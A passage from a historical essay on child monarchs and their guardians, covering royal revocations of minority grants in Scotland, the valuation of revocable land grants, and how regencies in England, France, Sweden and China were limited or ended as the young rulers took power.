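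Private law had a similar remedy for ordinary children. Someone who had made a bargain while under age could ask a court to set it aside by proving that he had been a minor and that the bargain had harmed him ("minority and lesion"). Roman law had protected people in this way up to the age of twenty-five, and Scots law, which kept the remedy until 1991, gave them four years after they turned twenty-one to act. In the 1685 case *Laird of Lamington v. John Jolly, Arrester* (BAILII), William of Lamington had agreed while under age to pay his uncle 600 merks a year, and he pleaded minority and lesion when he faced a claim for the money. The other side argued that he should have revoked the contract within the permitted years and had not. William answered that he did not need to, because his grandfather, who was legally responsible for him, had never consented to it.

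Kings borrowed the language as well as the idea. The parliamentary acts of 1633, which Linguistic DNA reproduces, refer to grants that kings had made in their minority "to their hurt and lesion". A private minor had to prove harm, but according to MacInnes a king could cancel everything his regents had granted.

The waiting period made sense for a king because a boy might come of age while a guardian still controlled him. James V's right to cancel grants, which Tudor Times dates from June 1526, was of no use while Angus held him. By twenty-five, he had governed for almost nine years and had had time to find out what he had lost.

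In 1537, around his twenty-fifth birthday, James revoked the grants of his minority. He also cancelled grants he had made since 1526 on "evil and false" advice, which extended a power meant to undo a child's losses to decisions he had made as an adult. Parliament ratified the revocation in December 1540, in what RPS lists as a separate act. MacInnes finds that James did not in practice try to take the land back. Instead, he used the revocation to make landholders ask him to ratify their titles, and charged them large sums for it. The crown recovered mostly money, and its relations with the landowners were worse for the rest of the reign.

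This fits Aghion and Tirole's point about decisions that are hard to reverse. Driving hundreds of families off their land would have been very hard for James, and charging them to stay was easier.

A guardian or landholder who knew that a revocation was coming could try to arrange a grant that would survive it. The acts of 1633, for example, cancelled grants that had reduced the crown's rent and targeted certain unlawful leases of the king's own lands that ran for more than five years. They spared hereditary leases that an adult king had made with parliament's consent and at a higher rent, as well as some grants that a king had confirmed as an adult. A careful landholder would therefore take a short lease, pay a proper rent, and ask the king to confirm it as soon as he came of age. These precautions benefited the crown even if no king ever carried out a revocation.

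### What a revocable grant was worth

Suppose a guardian gives a supporter land that brings in £100 at the end of each year, and the king can cancel the gift after ten years. In early seventeenth-century Scotland the law allowed lenders to charge 10 per cent interest, and in 1633 parliament voted to cut this to 8. At 10 per cent, £100 a year for ever is worth £1,000 today, because £1,000 lent out would earn the same income. The first ten payments account for £614 of that, and the later ones for £386.

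If the holder is certain to lose the land after ten years, the gift is worth only £614 to him. If he thinks there is an even chance of losing it, the gift is worth £614 plus half of the £386, or £807.

| The holder's prospects | Value at 10 per cent | Value at 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Secure for ever | £1,000 | £1,250 |
| Even chance of losing the land after ten years | £807 | £961 |
| Certain to lose the land after ten years | £614 | £671 |

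The threat of revocation therefore reduces the value of a grant by up to two-fifths at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and by nearly half at 8 per cent. This weakens a guardian who uses grants to win supporters, because he has to give away more of the king's land for the same support, though the king can recover it.

A threat of revocation can also make holders treat the land badly. A wood might bring in £20 a year, or £180 at once if the holder cuts it all down. The yearly income is worth £200 to a secure owner, so he leaves the trees standing. It is worth only £123 to a man who expects to lose the land in ten years, so he fells them. He also won't spend £700 on drainage that would add £100 a year, because ten years of that extra income is worth only £614 to him. The king would get the land back without trees or drains.

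Compositions like James V's reduce this damage because a holder who expects to stay has a reason to look after the place. If he expects to pay £300 for a confirmation in year ten, the present value of that payment is £116. But he will pay only if he believes that the king, and the kings after him, will honour the confirmation.

### Charles I's revocation

Charles I became king in March 1625, when he was twenty-four and still young enough to revoke. But he had never been a child king with others governing Scotland for him. His lawyers relied instead on his time as prince of Scotland, when he was a boy and others had granted away the prince's lands. MacInnes calculates that in the last year of the previous reign those lands brought in just over £704 Scots, against £127,365 from the crown lands. Charles argued that a loss to the prince was a loss to the crown, and on 12 October 1625 he issued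 a general revocation.

Charles mainly wanted the estates of the old Catholic church. After the Reformation, his predecessors had turned many abbeys into hereditary lordships, whose owners also collected teinds, the Scottish tithes. He also meant to cancel hereditary offices such as sheriffdoms, and to reverse changes made since 1540 in the terms on which men held land from the crown. Other parts of the scheme had no cut-off date, and some reached back much further. Church estates, including those of the bishops, accounted for over 42 per cent of the ordinary tax assessment, so the scheme affected a large share of Scotland's wealth.

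Charles had respectable reasons. He wanted to pay parish ministers properly, to let smaller landowners gather in their harvests without waiting for a lord to take his teind (tithe), and to reduce hereditary control of the courts. He also offered compensation. But he did not explain his purpose for nearly seven months, during which landowners heard only rumours.

In November 1625 Charles I's own councillors warned him that if he could undo what adult kings had done, no future grant by an adult king could be secure. In January 1626 the earl of Mar, his treasurer, told him that he could not even give landowners new titles to replace the old ones, since people could challenge those too after he died. When other councillors compared his draft revocation with his father's of 1587, they concluded that nobody could be sure of any inheritance granted since Fergus I, Scotland's legendary first king.

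By claiming more power to undo old grants, Charles made his own promises worth less. A landowner who expected one revocation could wait for it, pay and then be safe, but under Charles's plan there was no point after which he would be safe. In the example above, suppose that the holder faces a 2 per cent chance each year, for ever, that some king will cancel his title. The land is then worth about £817 to him, only slightly more than if he had an even chance of losing it in year ten. He also has no reason to pay much for a confirmation, because it may be no safer than the title he has.

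Landowners were slow to comply. Charles offered compensation to those who surrendered their church property before 1 January 1627, but by then only five lords had approached him and none had settled. In Fife, Lord Coupar's tenants used his expected surrender as an excuse to stop paying rent. Three noblemen went to the royal court to ask for a parliament. Charles refused to see them until they had apologised and rewritten their petition. He then set up a commission to negotiate, which let smaller landholders keep their land and paid the great lords for their rights over them.

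An act of 1617 also protected anyone who had held land for forty years. It allowed thirteen years for challenges to titles that were already that old, so the deadline was June 1630. Charles could not summon everyone before then, so in March 1630 he had his judges rule that a proclamation at the market crosses would stop the time limit from running for all landowners at once. In his letter to the judges, dated the previous November, he admitted that many holders of church land had still not submitted and that his commissioners had not yet begun on the offices, the crown lands or the changed terms of tenure.

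Parliament ratified the revocation in 1633. The text was less drastic than the rumours of 1625, since most of its clauses cancelled only unlawful grants. But it also said that anyone the king let keep property covered by the act gained no right to it, and that the king or his successors could take it at any time. Eleven of Charles's pensioners, including the duke of Lennox, got their pensions exempted by name.

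Five years later most of the Scottish political class signed the National Covenant against Charles's government. A new prayer book set off the revolt, and historians have usually attributed the revolt to religion. MacInnes argues that the revocation had already lost Charles the goodwill of the landowners and made his officials less willing to defend him. Sir James Balfour, writing at the time, thought the revocation had "layed opin a way to rebellion". The revolt came twelve years after the revocation, so it is hard to say how much the revocation contributed. But two of the three noblemen Charles had sent away in 1626, Rothes and Loudoun, became leaders of the Covenanters. The scheme had also brought in far less than promised.

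### What revocation could not reverse

Revocation worked best on things that still existed when the king grew up, such as land, offices and pensions. Even with land, he might not get back what the guardians had given away. In the act of 1633, Charles claimed the sites of royal castles "although now demolished", but the act could not restore the buildings.

Money was harder to recover. In 1217, after Louis of France's invasion of England failed, Henry III's guardians promised Louis 10,000 marks for peace, two and a half times what the confirmations of 1227 were supposed to bring in. It was probably a good bargain, but Henry could not have cancelled a bad one by writing to his own sheriffs.

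Louis VIII of France conquered Poitou from Henry III of England in 1224, when Henry was sixteen. Henry could revoke a grant to an English earl because the earl lived under English law, but he needed an army to take Poitou back. He spent years raising money for an expedition but achieved little when he sailed in 1230.

Revocation also could not help people who had died under the guardians' rule. The earl of Lennox died trying to free James V, and in 1861 the dowagers had Sushun beheaded within days of his arrest. James and the Tongzhi emperor could at most have restored property or honours to the dead men's families. Nor could a king revoke anything if he died too young, as Edward V did.

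## Wills, parliaments and popes as enforcers of the limits

A king who came of age could revoke his guardians' grants, but while he was a child someone else had to stop a guardian who broke the rules. The king who had made the rules was usually dead, so the child needed a third party with both the strength and the interest to back him, which Pantoja and colleagues say a dictator also needs.

### Louis XIII's declaration

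In April 1643 Louis XIII of France was dying, and his elder son was four. He made his wife, Anne of Austria, regent, but wrote that she could not have the knowledge of state affairs that comes only with long experience. So he gave her a council that included his brother Gaston, duke of Orléans; the prince of Condé; Cardinal Mazarin; and the chancellor, Pierre Séguier. The council would decide on war, peace and money by majority vote. Anne could not fill high offices without its advice, and nobody could change its size.

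Louis tried to make this arrangement last. The jurist Hugo Grotius, then Sweden's ambassador in Paris, described the scene in a letter to C. Marin of 20 April 1643. The king sent for some twenty judges of the Parlement, brought in his family and the peers, and apologised that the room was too small to seat everyone. They all swore loyalty to the future king and listened to the declaration. Anne and Gaston also had to sign it and swear to keep it.

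But Louis set a penalty only for Gaston. If he disobeyed, he would lose his post as lieutenant general of the kingdom, and the king's subjects were not to obey him. Nobody had the power to remove Anne if she disobeyed, and she had already protested before two notaries that she signed only out of obedience to her husband.

Louis XIII died on 14 May. Four days later Anne went to the Parlement, where two noblemen carried in the new king, Louis XIV. He told the judges that he had come to show them his goodwill and that the chancellor would say the rest. Gaston and Condé gave up the powers the declaration had given them, and Condé remarked that affairs never go well when authority is divided. Omer Talon, who spoke for the crown, argued that a council should persuade a regent, not compel her. The judges gave Anne full control of the government, with the right to choose her own councillors and ignore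 their majority. Chancellor Séguier read out the judgment, which also ended his own vote over her decisions.

Chancellor Séguier read the ruling in the name of the young Louis XIV. It removed the limits that Louis XIII had placed on Anne of Austria's regency for their son's benefit, and Anne used the boy's presence to obtain it. The councillors had little reason to resist, since Gaston d'Orléans remained lieutenant general and became head of the regent's councils, with Condé as his deputy.

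The judges received much less. Anne told them she would welcome their advice, and they expected more political influence and Mazarin's return to Italy. But she kept Mazarin, who led the government until he died in 1661. In 1648 the judges' quarrel with him started the Fronde, a revolt that lasted five years.

### The price of a regency in 1715

Louis XIV also tried to limit a regent. In August 1714 he deposited his sealed will with the Parlement, where three officers held the keys. When he died on 1 September 1715, his heir was his five-year-old great-grandson, Louis XV. The natural regent was Louis XIV's nephew Philippe, duke of Orléans. Under the peace treaties, Orléans would inherit the throne if the boy died, because the king of Spain had renounced his claim to France.

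The will dealt with this much as Fortescue would have advised. Orléans would only head a council that could outvote him. The duke of Maine, Louis XIV's illegitimate son, would supervise the boy's upbringing and command the household troops. Louis had also made Maine eligible for the throne, but several princes, including Orléans, stood ahead of him.

The Parlement met the next day. Orléans asked the judges to consider his rights by birth separately from the will. He also said the dying king had told him that if anything in the arrangements was not right, "it will be changed". No other witness to this remark appears in the record. The judges read the will and made him regent.

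Orléans then said he wanted to be free to do good, and that they could tie him as tightly as they liked to stop him doing harm. He accepted majority voting in the council on public business, a rule Anne had escaped in 1643. But he kept appointments and rewards out of the vote and obtained the right to add and remove councillors. Northumberland had shown in England that a majority rule does little to restrain the man who picks the members. Orléans also took command of the household troops from Maine, who had asked for his responsibility for the king's safety to be more than nominal.

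According to Swann (2001), in *Politics*, Orléans struck a deal with leading judges before they set the will aside, and he backed it with soldiers and with favours for the princes. The judges wanted to be able to make a formal protest, or remonstrance, against a new royal law before registering it. A law took effect in a region once the parlement there had registered it, and since 1673 the judges had been free to protest only afterwards. Orléans let them protest first from 15 September. Hurt (2002), in *Louis XIV and the parlements*, adds that he put several judges on his new administrative councils and gave a good deal of money to their first president, Jean-Antoine de Mesmes. Hurt thinks the judges had the law on their side in setting the will aside, so the deal may only have made them more willing to do what they would have done anyway.

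They used the recovered right mostly over money. In September 1717 they made the government drop a plan to charge Parisians for street cleaning and lamps. They also pressed for their own arrears, since in 1715 the crown owed them about two years' salary and interest on loans Louis XIV had forced them to make. Although Orléans had reason to be grateful to them, he did not pay them in full, and in 1716 his government cut the interest from 5 per cent to 4.

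In August 1718, the judges tried to restrain the bank of the Scottish financier John Law. Orléans responded by summoning them to the Tuileries palace, filling the courtyard with soldiers, and having new rules registered in front of the eight-year-old king. The judges could still protest before registering a law, but only against laws that the government had sent them. If they missed a one-week deadline, the law would count as registered. The rules also barred them from discussing finance and affairs of state. Early on 29 August, musketeers arrested three of the most outspoken judges at home.

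On the day he announced the new rules, Orléans also took the supervision of the king's education away from Maine and gave it to the duke of Bourbon. This removed the last important safeguard in Louis XIV's will. Louis XV came to no harm, and Swann finds no sign that Orléans let his own interest in the throne conflict with the boy's. But the judges could not have known in 1715 that he would behave well. People had spread rumours that he had poisoned his relatives, and although Louis XIV despised the rumours, he never fully trusted his nephew.

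The English lords had also refused to let a dead king's will bind the realm in 1422, but they wanted to keep power from a guardian, Gloucester, whereas the French judges wanted to give a guardian more. The lords would share whatever power Gloucester failed to get. The judges of the Parlement had no prospect of governing France, so they could gain most by helping a regent who would owe them something.

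### An overlord in Rome

Henry III of England had a protector, the pope, whom no guardian could replace. Henry's father, King John, had made himself the pope's vassal in 1213. Norgate relates that before bishops crowned Henry at Gloucester in October 1216, the boy did homage to the pope for England and Ireland and promised to keep paying the 1,000 marks a year that John had owed. The pope's legate, Cardinal Guala, received the homage.

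Two weeks later Guala presided over a council at Bristol as the overlord's representative. He made every man present swear loyalty to Henry. He then banned most church services in Wales, a penalty called an interdict, because Wales supported the rebel barons. He also renewed his excommunication of the rebels and their ally, Louis of France.

The next day the guardians reissued Magna Carta in Henry's name and on Guala's advice. The previous pope had annulled John's version in 1215. The reissue left out the clause that had allowed twenty-five barons to seize the king's castles and lands if he broke his word. Even so, rebels could now get much of what they had fought for with the pope's approval and without replacing the king.

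Louis kept fighting despite the church's penalties, and gave up only after his side lost a battle at Lincoln and another at sea in 1217. Guala was more useful in keeping the king's own party together. Brooke (1961), in *From Alfred to Henry III, 871–1272*, remarks that a group of regents can seldom work together without friction, and credits the regents' early success to Guala's skill and William Marshal's prestige. Guala could instruct any of the lords without being a rival for the regency.

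Guala left in 1218. His replacement, Pandulph, shared in the government after Marshal died, so he was supervising his own colleagues. His most urgent problem was that many of the men who had held royal castles during the war would not leave them. In May 1220 the barons swore to give up the castles on demand, and the pope wrote that nobody should hold more than two. In June the king's army took two castles from the count of Aumale, who rebelled the following winter. Pandulph excommunicated him, and another army besieged his castle at Bytham until it surrendered. As in 1217, the church needed soldiers to enforce its sentence, but the sentence made it harder for other lords to join the count.

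Pandulph resigned as legate in July 1221. Stephen Langton, archbishop of Canterbury, did not want a legate outranking him in his own province, and had persuaded the pope not to send another while Langton lived. The pope still intervened by letter, as he did over the king's seal in 1223, but nobody in England now had authority over all the guardians. Hubert de Burgh and Peter des Roches soon led rival parties. Brooke thinks that de Burgh, whom the greater barons distrusted, could not have survived without Langton's steady support. Langton had considerable authority, but he used it to help one guardian against another.

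The pope's 1,000 marks were worth about £667, roughly 3 to 4 per cent of the crown's revenue in the later 1220s. The pope would probably have lost this money if Louis, whom his legate had excommunicated, had become king. A guardian could also offer the pope money, but only Henry could offer him an undisputed claim to be overlord of England.

### What a tax could buy

The guardians also depended on the king's subjects, because the crown's ordinary income would not pay for a serious war. After Poitou fell in 1224, Gascony was Henry's last large possession in France, and the guardians asked a great council, a meeting of the leading bishops and barons, for a tax to defend it. In return for the tax, Henry issued the Magna Carta of 1225, along with a charter limiting the royal forests.

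The tax raised about £40,000, at least twice the crown's normal yearly revenue, and an army under Henry's younger brother Richard held Gascony. Two years earlier William Brewer, an old servant of John's, had argued that nobody had to observe the charter because the barons had extorted it by force. The council therefore had the 1225 version state that Henry granted it of his own free will, and record the tax that his subjects gave in return. Langton and the other bishops excommunicated anyone who broke it.

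Henry's subjects had less hold over him once they had paid the tax. As an adult, he could have argued that a promise he made at seventeen did not bind him. But in 1237 he needed another tax, and his subjects made him confirm the charters with an express statement that they held even though he had been under age when he granted them. They did not have to rely on his good faith indefinitely, because he would eventually need more money.

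Magna Carta mostly protected the people who had paid for it. It regulated lords who managed the estates of ordinary underage heirs, but not the men who had charge of the king. Henry got Gascony from the bargain, which he could not have recovered later by revoking anything.

### Sweden's five officers

Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden died at the battle of Lützen in November 1632, leaving the throne to his five-year-old daughter, Christina. His chancellor, Axel Oxenstierna, wrote a plan of government and said the king had approved it. The Riksdag, the assembly of the Swedish estates, adopted this Form of Government on 29 July 1634. It put the kingdom under five great officers: the steward, constable, admiral, chancellor and treasurer. Each ran one branch of government through a board of officials, and together they were regents whenever the ruler was a child.

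Separate departments made it hard for any one officer to run the whole government. But the steward was Oxenstierna's brother and the treasurer was his cousin, so one family held three of the five posts.

The Riksdag, an assembly of nobles, clergy, townsmen and peasants, might have checked the regents, who needed its help to raise money and men for the war in Germany. Its peasant estate represented only those who owned their land or farmed the crown's; the nobles were supposed to speak for their own tenants. This mattered because the regents paid for the war partly by selling crown land and revenues to nobles, which left the other taxpayers with more of the burden. Those taxpayers therefore had a selfish reason to want Christina's inheritance kept whole, but the nobles, including the regents, stood to benefit from its sale, and sales went on throughout the minority.

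The regents handed over the government to Christina in December 1644, when she turned eighteen, and Oxenstierna stayed on as her chancellor. She soon clashed with him over the succession, because she wanted her cousin Charles Gustav to follow her and he did not. At the Riksdag of 1650 the clergy, townsmen and peasants demanded that the nobles give back crown land. Christina encouraged them until the nobles accepted Charles as hereditary heir, then let the demand drop. She passes the test of handover because she forced through a decision that her former guardian opposed. The estates had been less useful to her when she was a child and could not bargain with them.

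### When the enforcer wanted what the child needed

All these enforcers took something for themselves, so self-interest alone does not distinguish the helpful ones. The pope could be relied on to support Henry's claim to the throne because his own claim depended on it. The Swedish peasants would have guarded the crown's land well if they had been stronger, because its loss hurt them. The Parlement of Paris could do well under any regent, and a regent could reward it, to the child's detriment, by restoring a right that Louis XIV had taken from it.

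An enforcer's interest could also match the child's on one subject and not on another. The French judges who attacked Law's bank in 1718 were among the crown's creditors, and Swann points out that the state paid off much of its debt in Law's inflated notes. Law's policy therefore hurt the judges but in some ways helped the king, who was their debtor. The judges had still looked like the king's allies when they opposed the bank, and the whole scheme did collapse in 1720 and ruin many people.

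Enforcers also had to act while the guardian still needed them. Anne and Orléans were weakest in the days after a king's death, and the Parlement could have asked them for almost anything then, including regular accounts of how they were governing. Instead it accepted promises in 1643 and, in 1715, a right that the regent could narrow once he felt secure. The English taxpayers did better because the king had to keep asking them for money.

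### The cost to the crown

Louis XV came to think that his guardian, the regent Orléans, had conceded too much. As an adult, he told Orléans's grandson that the regent was to blame for his troubles with the parlements, which had come to oppose his government persistently. On this view, those who protect a child king from a bad guardian may also leave him with less power as an adult.

Swann calls the complaint unjust. France was full of discontent after more than twenty years of war, and he sees the right to protest as a safety valve that also won Orléans allies when Orléans badly needed them. Hurt notes that even the historians most sympathetic to Orléans have called granting it a political mistake. But he also finds officials predicting, from 1709 onwards, that the courts would revive once Louis XIV was dead, so refusing them the right might only have started the quarrel sooner. In Hurt's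 account, the confrontation of 1718 restored most of the control Louis XIV had held over the courts. If so, Louis XV inherited both the problem of the judges and a method for dealing with them.

The objection is stronger for England. Brooke thinks that Henry III's minority gave the barons experience of a government that consulted them regularly, and that they missed it when he grew up and ruled through his own servants. In 1258 they forced him to accept a council of fifteen whose advice he had to take. But Brooke also gives many causes unrelated to the minority, including Henry's secrecy and his favours to his wife's foreign relatives. The worst was an enormous debt to the papacy, which Henry had agreed to pay so that his younger son could be king of Sicily. The papacy, which had protected him as a child, was now one of the main reasons he was in trouble, although in 1262 the pope released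 him from his oath to the barons. Brooke adds that nobody suggested doing without a king, even when the barons held Henry prisoner. In 1216, by contrast, he had been in danger of losing the throne, because Louis held nearly half the kingdom, including London.

In Sweden the estates eventually made the crown stronger. Charles XI became king at four in 1660, and his regents let nobles take over crown land. In 1680 the Riksdag turned against the regents, and a commission made them or their heirs repay huge sums. The estates also rejected the Form of Government of 1634 and declared that the king need not follow his council's advice. The clergy, townsmen and peasants had wanted the land back for thirty years, and now an adult king wanted it too.

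## Taking power at majority, and regencies that never ended

Charles XI could take back the crown's land in 1680 because he was by then an adult whose orders people obeyed. Child rulers already had formal authority, so coming of age legally only ended their guardians' right to act for them. The guardians often had a large say in when that happened.

### Fixed and declared majorities

In August 1374 Charles V of France tried to stop guardians from deciding when a king came of age by fixing the majority of French kings at fourteen. Under the law, a guardian could not delay the date by claiming that the king was not ready, and everyone knew in advance when the guardian's orders would lose their force. *La Première Loi du royaume* (Grévin, 2021) traces the law's text to legal, theological and philosophical sources.

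The princes set the rule aside the first time it applied, when they cut short the duke of Anjou's regency in 1380. On 2 October the lawyer Jean des Mares told an assembly of princes and bishops that the new king, Charles VI, was only twelve (he was eleven) and a minor by the custom of France. According to the record, which Isambert, Decrusy and Jourdan print in *Recueil général des anciennes lois françaises*, Anjou had nevertheless *aagé* ("aged") the king so that Charles could govern in his own name. His uncles kept the real power until Charles dismissed them in November 1388, when he was nineteen.

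The chronicler Michel Pintoin's speeches from the debates of 1380 are poor evidence of what anyone argued. Jostkleigrewe, reviewing *La Première Loi du royaume*, reports Grévin's finding that the speeches rework the wording of the 1374 law.

Later French governments reinterpreted the age of majority. In 1563 the chancellor, Michel de L'Hôpital, argued that a king came of age at the start of his fourteenth year, on his thirteenth birthday. Charles IX had just turned thirteen. His mother, Catherine de' Medici, had been governing for him and went on doing so, but she could now issue orders in the name of a king of full age.

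A fixed age of majority protected a king from a guardian who wanted to delay handing over power, but not from one who governed through a king who was legally an adult, as the earl of Angus did with James V of Scotland. Where no law set an age, a guardian could do either.

### Henry III's powers, one at a time

England had no such law in the thirteenth century. In 1219, according to History Today's *The Minority of Henry III*, the legate Pandulph complained that people were calling Henry III "not a king but a boy". In 1222 the king's council seems to have expected him to come of age at twenty-one. Norgate infers this from a deal with Donell of Thomond, an Irish king, who paid 200 marks to have his rent cut by 30 marks a year until Henry's majority. Donell would have needed nearly seven years to recover his payment, and Henry turned twenty-one in October 1228.

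A late majority suited Hubert de Burgh, who ran the government as justiciar, but not Peter des Roches, Henry III's former tutor, who was losing influence every year. Norgate thinks des Roches could recover it only if Henry gained a voice in the government while still young enough to listen to his old teacher. Hubert later accused des Roches of sending an envoy to Rome to have the king declared of age, although Hubert himself had attested the envoy's letter of accreditation.

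Pope Honorius III wrote four letters on 13 April 1223. He told Hubert de Burgh, Peter des Roches and the judge William Brewer to let Henry III dispose freely of his kingdom and to give back the royal castles they held, and he sent similar orders to the earl of Chester. He told the vice-chancellor to seal only what the king wanted, and the barons to obey Henry or risk excommunication. That autumn a great council partly carried out these orders. Henry could now decide who held his castles, lands and wardships, but the ban on permanent grants stayed in force.

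Hubert seems to have used Henry's new power before Henry did. According to Falkes de Bréauté, a soldier who had served King John and became one of Hubert's enemies, two barons came to court and could not leave until they had assigned the castles of Hereford and Gloucester to Hubert. The earls of Chester, Gloucester and Aumale decided to complain to Henry in person. Hubert took Henry to Gloucester after telling him, according to Falkes, that the earls meant to kidnap him. The earls and their allies then tried to take the Tower of London by surprise and failed. When they came before the king in December, they said they had no quarrel with him and wanted only to remove Hubert. Des Roches swore to bring Hubert down even if it cost him everything he owned, and walked out.

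Neither Hubert nor his rivals would give up their castles while the other side kept theirs. Archbishop Langton solved this at Northampton over Christmas. He excommunicated everyone who disturbed the realm and summoned Hubert's opponents, who agreed to surrender their castles if Hubert and everyone else did the same. On 29 December each man handed over a glove or a hat as a token. The next day the king appointed new keepers to twenty-five castles. Fifteen of these went to bishops, whom neither side had much reason to fear.

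Falkes complained that Hubert's side had kept its castles, and the chronicler Ralph of Coggeshall also thought that Hubert had recovered his. Norgate checked this against the government's records. Officially, Hubert lost six of his seven castles and kept only the Tower. But he had recovered Rochester by March 1225, and he held four of the original seven when he fell from power in 1232. Only five of the thirteen displaced keepers had joined the attempt to oust Hubert. The changes of sheriff were less balanced, since four of the five sheriffs who lost counties were his opponents.

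Norgate believes that from December 1223 Henry really governed, within his limits, while relying mainly on Hubert's advice. Her one good piece of evidence is from January 1224, when Langton asked Henry to confirm Magna Carta and Brewer objected. Henry, who was sixteen, overruled Brewer, saying "what we have sworn we are all bound to observe". But he was siding with Langton, the most powerful churchman in England, so this is only weak evidence that he could have refused Hubert anything.

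In January 1227 Henry gained the power to make permanent grants. According to the letters Carpenter summarises, the decision was made by Langton and the magnates as well as by Henry, and according to Archontology nobody formally declared him of age. He passed the test of handover only in 1232, when he dismissed Hubert at twenty-four. By then des Roches was back at his side, and Henry dismissed him too in 1234 only under pressure from the bishops. One advantage of the slow transfer was that no guardian faced losing everything on a single day, so none had a strong reason to seize the king beforehand.

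### Edward III and the men in his household

Edward III was fourteen when he replaced his deposed father in 1327. Parliament gave him a council, but Roger Mortimer, the ally of his mother Isabella, did not belong to it. Mortimer governed through the queen and through followers he placed around the king. He held no office that would end when the king came of age, so no lord could tell him that his term had expired.

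*The Eventful Parliament of November 1330* (Warner, 2014) quotes the charges parliament later heard against Mortimer, including that he had set men to spy on Edward in his own household, so that the king "was like a man living in custody". Mortimer and Isabella put down an open revolt by the earl of Lancaster in the winter of 1328–29. In March 1330 they executed the king's uncle, the earl of Kent. Mortimer's agents had tricked Kent into plotting to free Edward II by persuading him that the dead king was still alive.

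Edward III could not raise an army without the spies noticing, but his friend William Montagu could travel. Montagu took the pope a letter on which Edward had written the words *Pater Sancte* (Holy Father) himself. Mortimer could control the seals and the clerks but could not easily produce the king's handwriting, so the pope could use it to tell Edward's own requests from those Mortimer and Isabella sent in his name. *19 October 1330* (Warner, 2012) dates the letter to 1329, while The National Archives' *Letter of Edward III to the Pope, carried by William de Mountagu* suggests about 1330.

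On 19 October 1330 Edward, not quite eighteen, and about two dozen young men entered Nottingham Castle through a secret tunnel and arrested Mortimer while he was meeting with his few remaining allies. Several of the raiders later became earls, and one raider was the brother of Mortimer's son-in-law. Mortimer had watched the king's household closely but had not kept him from making friends there, and once Mortimer was captured, no army was ready to fight for him.

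Edward announced the next day that he would govern with the advice of the magnates, and within four days of the arrest he had summoned a parliament. It condemned Mortimer while he was bound and gagged, and he was hanged on 29 November. Edward had clearly taken over the government, but he could not reverse the damage Mortimer and Isabella had done. By Warner's figures, they had begun with nearly £80,000 in the treasury and left £12. Kent was also dead, though Parliament could still pardon his followers.

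### Kangxi, Oboi and the lucky day

The Kangxi emperor of China had more help from his family. According to *Policies and Institutions of the Oboi Regency 1661–1669* (1973), the will that named his four regents in 1661 was a forgery, and historians suspect the regents and the boy's grandmother, the empress dowager Xiaozhuang, of forging it. The four regents governed together for about five years. After 1666 Oboi, the most aggressive of them, pushed the others aside.

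By then Kangxi had married a granddaughter of another regent, Sonin, which gave Sonin's powerful family a reason to support him. Sonin died in August 1667. *Timeline of the Oboi regency*, by the Wikipedia editor Madalibi, summarises what followed, drawing mainly on the historians Jonathan Spence and Lawrence Kessler. The remaining regents agreed with the grandmother that Kangxi, who was thirteen, would rule in person one day but was still too young. She suggested asking the Ministry of Rites to pick a lucky date for him to begin. The regents agreed, expecting a date some years away, but the ministry chose one four days away.

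Declaring Kangxi of age changed little at first. Suksaha, Oboi's rival among the regents, asked to retire. Within two weeks, a council of princes and ministers had convicted him of twenty-four crimes and he had been executed. The orders carried Kangxi's name, but they don't show whether he wanted the execution or could not prevent it.

The emperor then found a safer way to challenge the regents' appointees. In December 1668 he asked the Jesuit astronomer Ferdinand Verbiest to examine the calendar they had prepared. Verbiest found serious errors, and a commission full of the emperor's supporters agreed with him. A boy of fourteen could not easily judge advice about war or taxes, but Verbiest's predictions included the length of a shadow at noon, which anyone could measure.

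In February 1669 Xiaozhuang moved Kangxi to a different palace, away from the imperial bodyguard, who were loyal to Oboi. On 14 June Kangxi had Oboi arrested, accusing him of favouritism in appointments, settling policy privately with his friends and blocking reports to the throne. The council tried the case under Prince Giyesu, an ally of the emperor, and recommended death for Oboi and many others. Kangxi confirmed nine of the death sentences, and Oboi died in prison. Sparing so many probably gave the rest of the faction less reason to fight.

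Chiculture's *Kangxi Emperor* tells the traditional story of Oboi's arrest, in which Kangxi wrestled every day with trusted teenagers until Oboi took it for a game, and then had them seize Oboi. Whether or not this happened, Kangxi needed armed men who did not answer to Oboi and a court that would convict him, and by 1669 he had both.

### Louis XIV's apprenticeship

Louis XIV kept his guardian, Cardinal Mazarin, after coming of age on 7 September 1651, two days after his thirteenth birthday. This was in the middle of the Fronde, and Mazarin, whom the rebels hated, was in exile. While Louis was a minor, the rebels could say that they were saving him from bad advisers. That was much harder to maintain once he was legally an adult and asked for Mazarin himself. The king's majority had strengthened Mazarin, who was back in Paris for good by early 1653.

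In 1659 Louis, then twenty, wanted to marry Mazarin's niece Marie Mancini. Mazarin and the king's mother, Anne of Austria, wanted him to marry a Spanish princess to secure peace with Spain. Mazarin sent Marie away and threatened to leave France with his whole family. Louis gave in, so he still fell short on the test of handover. But Mazarin used his power to stop his own niece from becoming queen, which is strong evidence that he was a faithful guardian, at least in that decision.

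Mazarin died on 9 March 1661. The next day Louis, now twenty-two, told his ministers that he would govern without a chief minister and forbade them to seal or sign anything without his orders. In September he ordered the arrest of Nicolas Fouquet, the finance minister who had hoped to take Mazarin's place.

Louis knew the work by then, because Mazarin had supervised his education since 1646, brought him into council meetings, gone through state business with him and taken him on campaign. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who does not expect to be overruled gains by informing his principal, and Mazarin in the 1650s was about as secure as a minister could be. He was also Louis's godfather and seems to have been fond of him.

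Education does not explain who gained power, though. Henry III had a careful education, and Norgate still describes a man whose will was fitful and easily influenced. Edward III and Kangxi had hardly governed when they seized power. Practice made a ruler better at using authority, but to get it he needed people who would act when he said no.

The table compares the date each ruler came of age, or gained full legal powers, with the date he got free of his chief guardian. It omits Edward III because nobody declared his majority.

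| Ruler | Full legal powers | End of the guardian's control | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangxi | August 1667, aged 13 | June 1669, by arrest | 2 |
| James V | June 1526, aged 14 | May 1528, by escape | 2 |
| Henry III | January 1227, aged 19 | July 1232, by dismissal | 5 |
| Charles VI | November 1380, aged 11 | November 1388, by dismissal | 8 |
| Louis XIV | September 1651, aged 13 | March 1661, by the guardian's death | 9 |

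The two rulers who used force or flight waited the shortest time. That may be because Oboi and Angus had made enemies who were ready to help the young rulers, whereas nobody needed to rescue Louis XIV from Mazarin. But the table includes only rulers who eventually took power.

### The Fujiwara and their grandsons

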